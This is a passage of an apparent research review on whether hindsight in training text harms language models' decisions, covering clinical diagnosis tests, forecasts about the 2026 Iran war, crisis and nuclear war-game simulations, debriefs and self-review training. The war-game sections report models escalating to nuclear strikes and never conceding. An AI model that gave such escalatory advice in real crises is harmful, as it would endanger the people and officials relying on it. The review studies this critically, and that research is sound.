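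| Braitsch and colleagues | 20 invented | The model | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| Cao and Chen | 188 real | The model | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None on the same task |
| Wu and colleagues | 400 real | The model | Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B | Best models ahead |
| Ferber and colleagues | Over 500 real, with a simulated patient | The model | MIRA | Level or ahead |
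| Brodeur and colleagues | 76 real | Hospital staff | o1 | Model ahead, most of all on arrival |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | 6,975 real | Hospital staff | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Higher recall on most diagnoses, more false alarms on dangerous ones |

Two of the 2026 studies that found serious failures did not have physicians do the same task. Braitsch and colleagues deliberately made the OncoRounds cases hard, so a score of 68 per cent might be poor or excellent by human standards. Where physicians took part in 2026, the best models usually kept up with them, including in the two tests where the model chose which facts to gather. So there is fairly strong evidence that models perform considerably worse when they must ask for information, but only weak evidence that their performance drops more than doctors' does.

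The tests that replay real records also misjudge some good decisions. If a model requests a second troponin test that the hospital never ran, it gets only the reply that no result exists, and the request still counts against it, even though ordering the test may have been wiser than what the doctors did. The reply also reveals to the model that the hospital's doctors didn't think the test was worth ordering.

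None of these studies tested GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, October 2026) included the somewhat older GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used 50 short written cases, not records that unfold over time. In OncoRounds, models released later tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.51), so the newest ones may well do better than these figures suggest.

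### What the models had learned from

None of these studies varied the training text to test whether hindsight caused the failures, though Braitsch and colleagues suggest a link. They write that training mostly on complete cases, which never show anyone gathering information, may make models less inclined to ask. They first give two other explanations, that models find it harder to use facts buried in the middle of a long text and that they do worse over many turns than with a single instruction. Both would fit a collapse in the last round, when the text is longest. They also note that inexperienced doctors make the same kinds of mistake and that medical education relies on complete cases. The resemblance is suggestive, but doctors and models could stop early for different reasons.

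The three medically adapted models in the chest-pain test scored no higher than the best general models of similar size, and they reached the step limit far more often. Wu and colleagues suspect that medical training adds knowledge without teaching models when to stop. That would fit the worry about hindsight, but developers had built these models on older general ones, which could also explain the difference.

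Li, Guo and colleagues came closest to an experiment on training. They further trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 113,814 emergency visits, with everything after admission removed from the input. Its F1 score for diagnoses with direct support was 0.51, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.40, so a model can evidently learn something useful from records made at the time. But they mainly compared it with other models, and they did not train a copy of Qwen3.5-4B on retrospective accounts of the same patients.

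Training also made the model less likely to mention dangers. Its warnings of the six dangerous conditions were right 78 per cent of the time, but it found only 54 per cent of cases, far fewer than the clinician. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute this to the answers it had learned from. If doctors suspected a heart attack and then ruled it out, the recorded diagnoses omitted the suspicion, so training rewarded the model for leaving out a danger until it was confirmed. When the evidence at admission directly supported a dangerous diagnosis, the model found 85 per cent of cases, more than any other system in the test. Most of the cases it missed were in patients whose confirming evidence had not yet arrived.

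## How do models reason about wars and crises whose outcome they cannot know?

The patients in the medical tests had already left the hospital, so researchers had to remove later information from their records. Researchers can skip this step when they test a model on a crisis that began after the model's training cutoff, which also avoids look-ahead bias. While the crisis is still going on, people don't know how it will end either.

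### A war that began after training ended

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments from the day before the attack to 6 March. For each moment, they questioned five models about the war and gave them news articles that 12 outlets had published by then, including repetitive and contradictory reports. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, but they left out the oldest once the text reached 480,000 characters.

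The models gave probabilities for 42 developments that the researchers could check. The researchers allowed each development at least a week to happen. The score for a forecast was 1 − |p − y|, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event had happened by the time of writing and 0 if not. Someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.5. The five models averaged 0.72.

| Type of question | Example | Number of questions | Average score |
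|---|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | Will gas prices rise after Qatar halts production? | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | Will Iran retaliate militarily? | 13 | 0.74 |
| Crossing of thresholds | Will the United Kingdom become directly involved? | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals | Will Iran pursue ceasefire talks? | 7 | 0.67 |

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that models handle economic consequences better than political intentions. That is plausible, but a single question accounts for much of the gap. On average, the models put the probability that Iran would withdraw from its commitments not to build nuclear weapons at 82 per cent, but it had not done so. Without that question, the average score for thresholds would rise from 0.67 to 0.72. The models did better on whether anyone would use nuclear weapons, to which they gave an average probability of 9 per cent.

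The scoring also rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who says so scores 0.58 on average, while one who claims to be certain it will happen scores 0.70. GPT-5.4, which tended to give less extreme probabilities than the others, came last with 0.63, and the other four scored between 0.73 and 0.75. No human forecasters answered the same questions, so it is hard to say whether 0.72 is good.

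At first, all five models predicted a fairly quick end to the conflict. On 27 February they gave American strikes an average probability of 81 per cent, but when asked for the most likely way out of the conflict, they described the military build-up mainly as pressure for a deal. In the first days of fighting, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted a decisive phase of two to four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted a ceasefire framework within two to eight weeks. As attacks spread to oil and gas facilities, the models stopped predicting a clean settlement and instead forecast that exhaustion and economic damage would force a pause. By 6 March they mostly predicted a fragile pause in four to eight weeks and a lasting settlement only after months or years.

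Risk.net's *Iran confusion makes the case for causal modelling* allows a rough check of the models' forecasts. It describes a forecast from 7 April, "before the ceasefire was announced", so the ceasefire came more than five weeks after the first strikes. Gemini's forecast of two to four weeks was too short, while Claude's early range still allowed for it. A ceasefire soon after 7 April would also fit the later forecasts of four to eight weeks.

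This change in the forecasts is weak evidence against slow revision, one of the four errors that the theory of imitation predicts. The model answered each question without seeing its earlier answers, so it had no earlier forecast to revise too slowly.

The study is more informative about whether models treat a new crisis as a repeat of an old one. The articles given to the models described Iran's weak response to American strikes in June 2025. Several models argued, correctly, that this episode was a poor guide to the new crisis. But Claude attributed that argument to analysts whose articles it had been given, so it may have chosen the better of two published views rather than working out the difference itself.

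### What the question-writers knew

Hindsight shaped the questions in this study. Li, Li and Zhou chose the 11 moments after the war had begun, partly by asking five people in the Middle East which ones they remembered most vividly. The models were asked about Qatar's gas and the British bases on Cyprus, but someone advising a government on 28 February would have had to think of these unprompted. One question for 27 February refers to "the announcement of Operation Epic Fury", which hints that a military operation was coming.

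Some later news also seems to have leaked into the articles, possibly because news sites updated their pages after publishing them. The paper prints five answers to a question, set just after the first strikes, about whether Iran would retaliate. Claude's answer mentions that Iran has already hit American bases in five countries and that Mojtaba Khamenei has succeeded his father as supreme leader, a succession the study's timeline dates to 3 March. Claude gave retaliation a 95 per cent chance, the highest of the five, but it apparently had a report that retaliation had already happened.

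These faults can be fixed, and the design is still much cleaner than asking a model to forget 2008. But the questions tested only forecasting. Researchers have mostly used games to see what models would do in a crisis.

### Models, students and experts

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with graduate students in four teaching exercises. Three were about international tensions in the Middle East, the Arctic and around Taiwan, and the fourth was about an American wildfire. Each group of students played one government or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from short menus. Except in the wildfire exercise, they then discussed the results and chose again.

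| Model | Same choice as the students, round 1 (%) | Same choice, round 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 26 |
| Mistral 3 | 48 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32 | 27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 25 | 23 |

The menus had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students' choices between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. None of the models clearly beat chance in the second round. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops.

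A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked each model for both rounds in a single answer, so the model chose its second set of actions without learning the results of the first, which the students had discussed before choosing theirs. Each model also chose for every government at once, so it didn't have to guess what other groups would do, as the students did. Only one student group played each role, so nobody knows how often two groups of people in the same role would have agreed.

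Both the models and the students tended to choose more severe actions in the second round, but the models' explanations sounded conciliatory. GPT-4o classified about a third of these explanations as mainly about stability and avoiding escalation. That category also included deterrence, so a model's explanation for threatening an opponent could fall into it.

An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared models with more experienced people. In it, 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, responded to a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then dealt with the consequences after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 8. Both models tended to escalate more than the experts in the first stage,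 but there was no clear pattern in the second. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did, which suggests that they would be poor stand-ins for particular people.

### Nuclear crises with no people in them

The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

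| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 (% of its games) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited nuclear strike or above | 86 | 79 | 64 |
| Threat against cities or above | 64 | 29 | 36 |
| All-out nuclear attack | 0 | 7 | 14 |

In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike. This may overstate actual nuclear use, because two of the higher levels are only threats. An all-out attack occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. Random accidents in the game made some nuclear-level actions more extreme than the player intended, and two of these accidents turned lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out attacks.

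One of those accidents turned GPT-5.2's final warning, which is a threat, into an attack. Gemini had predicted another threat, while noting that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real attack, and Payne counts this forecast among Gemini's dramatic failures. Gemini underestimated how severe the threat would be, but it was right about the kind of action GPT-5.2 chose. Calling the forecast a failure because of a random accident comes close to outcome bias.

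No model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. This could be an example of the predicted shortage of reversible steps. Payne finds it puzzling and suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in.

The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation for why the models never conceded. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained ground in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. The models did not see the numbers assigned to the actions, but they could see which side was gaining. Several briefings also included warnings that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to attack. A person who wanted to win might never have conceded either, but this can't be checked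 because the game had no human players.

The models had good reason to be uncertain about their opponents, who could bluff and whose accidents looked deliberate. They had much better information about the military facts, because every turn gave figures for both sides' forces. The menu of actions had almost no options for gathering more information, and its only reconnaissance flights were combined with border incursions. These games therefore can't show whether a model would look for information before using force.

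### Different advice for different countries

*AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* summarises a larger but simpler test by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. International relations scholars wrote 400 scenarios, which produced more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. Some models were much more likely than others to recommend escalation. All of them recommended it more often to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. They also strongly favoured cooperation, especially when advising the United States and Britain.

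The summary compares models with one another, not with people, and covers an earlier generation from around early 2025. Its most useful finding here is the difference between countries. This resembles the effect of a false date in Jia's economic tests, since in both cases a label with historical associations seems to change the answer. Written scenarios of this kind have no known outcome, but a model doesn't have to deal with the consequences of its first decision or find out that a report was wrong.

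### What a war game can show

In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (*War on the Rocks*), Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating such experiments as war games. They argue that war games are for studying how people judge under pressure, and that much of their value lies in the discussion afterwards, when players explain what they were thinking. Without human players, they argue, the results are evidence about language models and provide little insight into a nuclear crisis between human leaders.

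Payne had already accepted part of this. He wrote that simulations with models could help strategists only after researchers had established where models reason like people and where they don't. He still hopes to use models to explore deterrence and alliances across thousands of games. His own tournament can't supply the comparison with people needed to establish where their reasoning is similar, so Panda and Reddie seem to be right on that point.

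Their objection is weaker when the results are used to predict how an AI adviser would behave, because that requires data about models, which the games provide. It remains doubtful whether a model that plays a ruthless leader in a game would give ruthless advice to a real official. In the Middle East study, models only forecast real events, whereas in the games they made decisions about invented ones. A model could sensibly estimate the chance of nuclear use in a real war at a few per cent and still launch a strike in a game that rewards it.

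### Past wars, later training or the prompt?

If models do escalate too readily, the histories they were trained on may be one cause. Panda and Reddie argue that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that few writers have explained how to accept defeat or stop a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private. Such doubts might appear in the classified records that the Pentagon has considered using for training, but public training text would contain few of them. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but uncertain.

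Even if they are right, the main cause would be which subjects strategists chose and which statements governments published, rather than hindsight. Strategists such as Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling wrote about nuclear wars that had not happened, and there has never been a nuclear war between two states for historians to write about. CSIS likewise says that the difference between countries reflects the training data, but its summary describes no experiment that changed the data. Lamparth and colleagues also note that nuclear use went up when the US military replaced human players with computer models in earlier war games, even though those programs had not learned strategy from reading histories.

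Payne thinks later training, particularly the stage that uses people's ratings of answers, made GPT-5.2 more restrained, because raters tend to prefer diplomatic language. (Panda and Reddie instead describe his hypothesis as an explanation for escalation.) In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back and lost every match against the other two models. Even at its most aggressive, it never chose an all-out attack and tried to limit its strikes to military targets. This fits Payne's hypothesis, but he had no access to OpenAI's training methods, and he notes that differences between the underlying models could also explain the behaviour. The CSIS result is open to similar doubt, because developers might have trained their models to be wary of helping Russia or China escalate.

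The evidence that the prompt and the rules affect behavior is better, because researchers can change them while keeping the model the same. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. It lost all four matches against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. Its training data and training method were the same in both sets of games.

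The deadline may not explain the whole effect, since the scenarios differed in other ways. In one scenario with a deadline, the player was told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that success "requires decisive nuclear action"; in another, that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a time limit would isolate the deadline's effect.

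Payne also considers whether the Cold War setting led the models to re-enact history. He rejects this mainly because the three models behaved so differently, when following the same history should have made them more alike. This isn't conclusive, because different models can draw different lessons from the same history. He also had the models swap countries, but that kept the Cold War setting for both sides. A better test would replace the Cold War with an unfamiliar kind of dispute.

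Excess confidence is even harder to trace, because these studies barely measure it, and the scoring in the Middle East study rewards it. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 tended to expect less aggression than its opponents showed, Gemini tended to expect more, and Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. If training on accounts of past wars had given all three models the same false expectation of how opponents behave, they should have erred in the same direction.

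Asking a model to express doubt may not help much either. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened to destroy the enemy's cities in the same turn.

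## Can accounts written afterwards still teach good decisions, and what could be added to them?

People learn from hindsight all the time. Soldiers, surgeons and firefighters often meet after an exercise or a real event to review what happened, and they tend to do better next time. This suggests that knowing the outcome doesn't only spoil people's judgement.

### What debriefs do for people

Such a meeting is called a debrief or an after-action review. In 2013, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined the results of 46 samples, covering 2,136 people and teams. Debriefs raised performance by 0.67 of a standard deviation on average compared with no debriefs, and a typical session took about 18 minutes. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this an improvement of roughly 25 per cent, but their percentages match shifts in rank, not increases in how much people got done. Someone in the middle of a group without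 debriefs would rise to about the 75th percentile of that group.

The true effect is probably somewhat smaller. The average effect was 0.58 for objective measures such as simulator scores, and 0.54 across all measures without three unusually large results. Many of the studies also didn't assign people to debriefs at random. But Keiser and Arthur's 2021 meta-analysis of 61 studies found an even larger average effect of 0.79.

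The two meta-analyses disagree on whether it helps to have a record of the event. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, Keiser and Arthur found reviews particularly effective when participants had a video or documents rather than memory alone. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found debriefs almost equally effective with recordings or similar aids (0.66) and without them (0.62), but only six of their samples were known to lack such aids.

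We can't conclude much from either result about people who only read about an event. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a meeting as a debrief only if participants worked out some of the lessons themselves, so they excluded cases in which a coach simply told people how to improve. Such a meeting may produce an *after-action report*, an organisation's written review of how it handled an event. But the participants also remember, if imperfectly, how things looked before the event ended, while later readers have only the report.

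*Tackling the Monday-Morning Quarterback* (Louie, Rajan and Sibley, 2007) describes a 1988 experiment by Bukszar and Connolly in which people were in much the same position as readers. Those who learned whether a business decision had succeeded or failed found the outcome more obvious than those who had to predict it, as in Fischhoff's experiments.

Louie and colleagues argue that hindsight can get in the way of learning. In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because a piece of foam had damaged its wing at lift-off. A NASA team had decided not to study the possible damage. Someone who concludes that the team should obviously have investigated may never ask about the institutional problems behind the decision, many of which analysts had also seen in the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The argument is plausible, but measuring how obvious a result seems doesn't show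 how well people decide next time.

People also judge their own decisions differently from other people's. In experiments that Louie and colleagues review, decision-makers thought their successes had been foreseeable but not their failures. A team that never examines its successes may therefore miss the ones that were mostly luck. Ellis and Davidi reported in 2005 that soldiers who reviewed both their successes and failures in navigation exercises improved more than those who reviewed only failures.

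### Asking fire commanders what they saw

An interviewer who asks the right questions can sometimes recover the context of a decision after the event. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers had tried riding along on emergency calls, but serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers waiting.

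Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then put the events on a timeline and went back through it, asking at each decision point what the officer had seen and known, what else he could have done, and why he chose as he did. Officers often said there had been no alternative, so the interviewer asked what a novice might have tried. The interviews produced 156 decision points.

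In one incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and he noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. An ordinary account might include only the crew's narrow escape. Klein's version also includes where the officer wrongly thought the fire was, what he expected the water to do, and the signs that didn't fit. Those details would be more useful to someone at the next fire.

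The officers rarely compared options. At 127 of the 156 decision points, they recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually worked. They made 132 of the decisions in under a minute. So a model that recommends one action quickly isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the officers kept checking whether the action was working. One sprayed water and waited for the white smoke that appears when a fire is going out. After about 30 seconds without seeing any, he began to doubt that he knew where the fire was.

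Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, named this interview technique the critical decision method and recommended it for designing training and decision aids. It is useful for both because it brings out signs that experts notice but manuals leave out.

The study's main weakness is that it relies on memory. Eleven of the 32 incidents were less than three months old, but four were more than five years old. Klein and colleagues argued that people remember unusual events well, but conceded that they couldn't tell how far officers were saying what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear. The interviewers also had to infer many of the alternatives and much of the time pressure, and they had no formal check on whether two people would code an interview the same way.

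Every officer also knew how the incident had ended. The officer in the burning house may remember the heat and the quiet because the floor then collapsed. If the floor had held, he might have forgotten both, and he would have been less likely to pick that fire for the interview.

Video can improve some parts of an account written afterwards. In 2015, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey used first-person footage from real incidents to guide the memories of British fire commanders. Footage shows the order of events and what was in view, but not what a commander noticed or believed. A commander who watches it may also come to remember seeing a detail that only the camera recorded.

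### A model that learns from reviewing its own attempts

In September 2026, Light, Cui and colleagues tested something like a debrief on a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B (*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*). The model tried to fix faults in real software and, after each attempt, wrote several reviews of what it had done. The researchers asked it to identify an assumption or decision that had mattered, the evidence for and against it, any correction, and the circumstances in which the lesson would apply.

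The researchers then trained the model on the reviews alone. Pretraining lowers the sum of −log p over every piece of a text. Here, the sum covered only the pieces of the review, with the log of the attempt supplied as input:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yⱼ | log, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

where y₁, y₂, … are the pieces of a review and T is the total number of pieces in all the reviews. Nothing in this formula rewards the model for repeating its actions. It also couldn't consult its old reviews during later attempts, so any benefit had to come from the changes that training made to the model itself.

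| Test of software repair | Before training (% solved) | After 20 rounds of training on reviews (%) | After 40 rounds of training with rewards for success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 44.2 | 49.2 | 48.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.9 | 26.8 or 29.0 (the paper gives both) | 25.3 |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so the model solved about 25 more than before. Its lead over the version trained with rewards is six problems, which could easily be chance. In a separate test, the researchers picked problems that the model had failed in all 64 of its first attempts. After training on its own reviews of one such problem, the model succeeded in 1.75 per cent of later attempts. For another problem, the rate was 3.29 per cent. These rates are tiny, but training with rewards can't start on such problems because there is no success to reward.

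All the text that Light and colleagues trained the model to produce was written after the event, and the model's decisions improved. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that such text teaches bad decisions because the writer knows what happened.

They also tested the effect of knowing the outcome by hiding the final verdict on whether the repair had worked. After training on reviews written without the verdict, the model again solved 49.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. But the model had usually run its own tests during the attempt, and these often gave a good indication of the result anyway.

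The emphasis of the reviews may matter too. The model solved 50.6 per cent of a set of 64 training problems when all passages counted equally, 54.2 per cent when the researchers doubled the weight of the passages about evidence, and 54.4 per cent when they doubled the weight of the corrections. A single round of training changed the model's predictions more when it was reading or searching files than when it was editing them. This suggests that reviews can influence how a model gathers information, but not that it gathered more or better information.

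### Why a published history is different

Light and colleagues trained their model to comment on an attempt using the log of that attempt. In the maths experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model on correct answers written with the solution in view. This taught it to answer like someone who already knew the solution, and it got much worse. The difference in training may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Histories read during pretraining are also commentaries, but they usually lack the log.

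| | A model's review of its own attempt | A published history |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence beside the account | A log of actions and results, shortened if long | Whatever the writer quotes |
| Events covered | Successes and failures | Mostly events with large consequences |
| Who made the decisions | The model that will act next | People with other abilities and aims |
| Chance to test the lesson | Another attempt soon afterwards | Rare |

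The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters most, but it offers some evidence on the last one. A version trained only on attempts and reviews produced before training began still solved 48.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on making new attempts and writing new reviews during training.

The missing log may matter more, and developers could address this by training models on after-action reports together with the records they are based on. Many of those records are secret or private, but Fogarty's report on the Vincennes, for example, comes with transcripts and message files.

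But the findings may not carry over to emergencies. Software usually gives quick and clear feedback, and someone reviewing a failed repair can find the line of code that caused the trouble. An official reviewing a lockdown can't rerun the epidemic without it. Light and colleagues also warn that a model can reinforce a plausible but wrong explanation, which would be harder to detect in a crisis than in software.

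### Models trained only on text up to a certain date

A developer can keep a model from learning how an event ended by training it only on text written before then. Kakhbod and Li (2025), in *NoLBERT*, used text from 1976 to 1995, including news, novels, parliamentary debates and records of Federal Reserve meetings. To check for later text, they chose 20 words that have since gained new meanings, such as "token", which can now mean a unit of cryptocurrency. They removed each word from one sentence that used the older meaning and one that used the newer, then measured how much probability the model gave the missing word. The probability was about 16 times higher, on average, in the older context.

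The test is reassuring about word meanings, but it could miss a few leaked facts. NoLBERT is also tiny, with 109 million parameters, and it can't advise on what to do in an emergency because it is built to analyse text rather than write answers.

Other models trained on documents from before a set date can generate text. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a family of twelve models with about 1.3 billion parameters each and yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Talkie, also from 2026, has 13 billion parameters and learned from English text published before 1931. It is hard to keep later facts out of the training text because some documents have the wrong date and some old books have newer introductions. An earlier version of Talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933.

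These models lack most knowledge of what happened after their cutoff, but their training text still includes accounts of earlier events written with hindsight. Talkie's includes books about the outbreak of the First World War by people who knew how the war had ended. NoLBERT's includes two decades of writing about the Vietnam War from after it was over. If retrospective accounts distort judgement, they could distort these models' judgement too.

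Dated models are more useful for testing. A researcher could give Talkie the reports of the European banking crisis of 1931 in the order they came in, and its training text would not include how the crisis ended. A leading model would be a better test subject, but nobody is likely to build one with an early cutoff. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) explains that it would cost too much and that there may not be enough old text.

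They propose suppressing the later knowledge when the model answers. Their method uses two small models, one trained on the text to be forgotten and the other on text to be kept. At each step it adjusts the large model's probability for every possible next piece of text:

new probability ∝ large model's probability × (keep model's probability / forget model's probability)^α

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose, as an invented example, that the large model gives "crash" 90 per cent and "recovery" 10 per cent. The forget model gives them 80 and 20, and the keep model 40 and 60. With α = 1, "crash" gets 0.9 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.45 and "recovery" gets 0.1 × 0.6/0.2 = 0.30. Scaled to add up to 100 per cent, these become 60 and 40, so the model is much less sure of the crash.

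Merchant and Levy applied this method to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that had memorised some company takeovers. Afterwards, the model recalled them much less often and scored almost as well as before on a test of general knowledge. The method can fail when the small models would format an answer differently from the large one, because the correction then reflects that difference in formatting. It also removes particular facts rather than habits, so a model made to forget that Lehman Brothers failed could still have learned from many other accounts that warnings usually turn out to be right.

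### Practice before the answer is known

Models can also practise on events whose outcome is hidden until they answer. Turtel and colleagues, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), gave a model with 14 billion parameters questions from a prediction market along with earlier news headlines, and trained it by scoring its predictions against what happened. It became at least as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1, and its probabilities matched the frequency of events much better than before.

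In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak and colleagues generated questions automatically from daily news and let their model search only a fixed archive of articles. The 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger ones on questions about May to August 2025. Its probabilities also became more reliable on tests unrelated to forecasting. This is encouraging because overconfidence is one of the errors that the theory of imitation predicts.

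This kind of practice can avoid outcome bias if the scoring is right. Suppose an event has a true chance q and the model states p. With the squared penalty that Li, Wang and colleagues used to score forecasts, the average penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. If the chance is 70 per cent, a model that says so has an average penalty of 0.21, and one that claims certainty has 0.30. (The score used in the study of the 2026 war with Iran rewarded certainty instead.) A single result may still punish a sensible forecast, but over thousands of questions the luck mostly evens out.

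Forecasting is only part of making a decision. In the gas example, practice would teach a model the useful fact that 30 per cent of reports are real leaks, but it wouldn't teach the model to inspect the building. Someone also has to write the questions, and if they know what happened, they may ask mainly about things that turned out to matter.

Simulated emergencies can include the actions that written accounts leave out. A designer can offer an inspection that uses up time or other resources, allow people to wait by the exits, and make 99 of every 100 alarms false. A simulator can also run the same decision a thousand times and grade it by the average result. In Baron and Hershey's bypass case, the physician would then get the same grade whether the patient lived or died. The model also practises dealing with the consequences of its own choices, which is the best-supported remedy for the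 errors that come from imitation.

Some simulators already exist for language models. *CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) generates wildfires on large maps. Teams of AI agents, each seeing only part of the map, must explore it and bring the fires under control. Several leading methods for organising such teams had serious trouble with coordination and planning. But the study tested the agents without training them, and there appears to be no published evidence that practice in simulated emergencies makes a language model decide better in real ones.

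What a model learns from a simulator depends largely on who writes the rules. In Payne's nuclear games, the side that acted more aggressively gained ground, so a model that practised there would probably learn to escalate. A designer who works from histories can also build hindsight into the simulator. If every alarm in it leads to something dramatic, a model will learn the same false base rate it could have learned from the histories.

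### Rebuilding what people knew

A language model could try to do for thousands of histories what Klein did in interviews, writing out the decision context at each decision point. Another model could then practise on these contexts without seeing how each history ends. This is attractive because histories are much more plentiful than logs.

Wu and colleagues did a limited version of this by having a model rewrite the chest-pain histories, though hints of the diagnosis may have remained in what the doctors chose to record.

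Histories of wars and disasters would be harder to repair. Deleting the ending doesn't restore the false alarms the historian left out, and a model used to fill the gaps might invent details that fit the known ending. If it worked from Cox's essay on the Vincennes, for example, the rebuilt context would look authentic but would present his disputed explanation of the "descent" as fact.

Researchers could measure how much hindsight enters a rebuilt context by using events for which good logs survive. They could have a model rebuild the context from a history written afterwards, then show some readers the rebuilt version and others the real log. If the first group guessed the outcome more accurately, the rebuilt version probably contained hindsight. Asking the model for several contexts that would support different outcomes might reduce the problem, since Roese and Vohs (2012) report that considering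 other explanations can reduce hindsight bias in people.

### The experiment that would isolate the effect

Even with these remedies, we would not know whether hindsight in the training text causes bad decisions. To find out, researchers would need to train identical models on matched texts about the same events, with and without hindsight, and then test them on the same emergencies.

| Training text (same events, same amount) | What it would help to show |
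|---|---|
| Written during the events | The comparison for all the others |
| Written afterwards | Whether retrospective accounts lead to worse decisions |
| Written during the events, with a short statement of the outcome added | Whether knowing the outcome is enough to cause the difference |
| Half written during and half afterwards | Whether adding records repairs the damage |

The starting model shouldn't already know the events. The DatedGPT model with a 2019 cutoff would be one candidate. Researchers could train one copy of it on text about the first months of the pandemic written at the time, and another on text about those months written in later years.

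Matching the texts would be difficult because most text from March 2020 is news and official bulletins, while later accounts include books and research papers. A difference between the models might therefore come from the type of writing. Old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles would be closer in style, though the later versions are longer and more accurate.

Von der Beck's dam experiment suggests a cleaner method. A language model could take the place of both groups of writers and, for each of thousands of invented emergencies, write two articles from the same news items, one with knowledge of the ending and one without. But the hindsight in these articles would be a language model's, which may differ from a historian's.

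The test should use new emergencies in which the model can request facts, with a penalty for each request, take reversible steps and change its mind. Researchers would grade each decision by its expected loss, given what the model could have known then. They would also record how often the model asked for information, how accurate its probabilities were, and whether it revised them when the evidence changed. Detecting a difference between 50 and 55 per cent good decisions would take roughly 1,600 independent decisions per model, by the usual statistical standards. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same text can produce somewhat different models.

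No published study appears to have done this. The hospital-records experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues did not include a matching model trained on retrospective accounts. Kim and colleagues compared matched training text and found that knowing the answer made a large difference, but Light and colleagues found that knowing the verdict made no difference. Neither result is about emergencies.

The full experiment could also give a misleading result if the models were too weak. A model with 1.3 billion parameters might handle staged emergencies so badly that all the versions scored about the same, whatever they were trained on.
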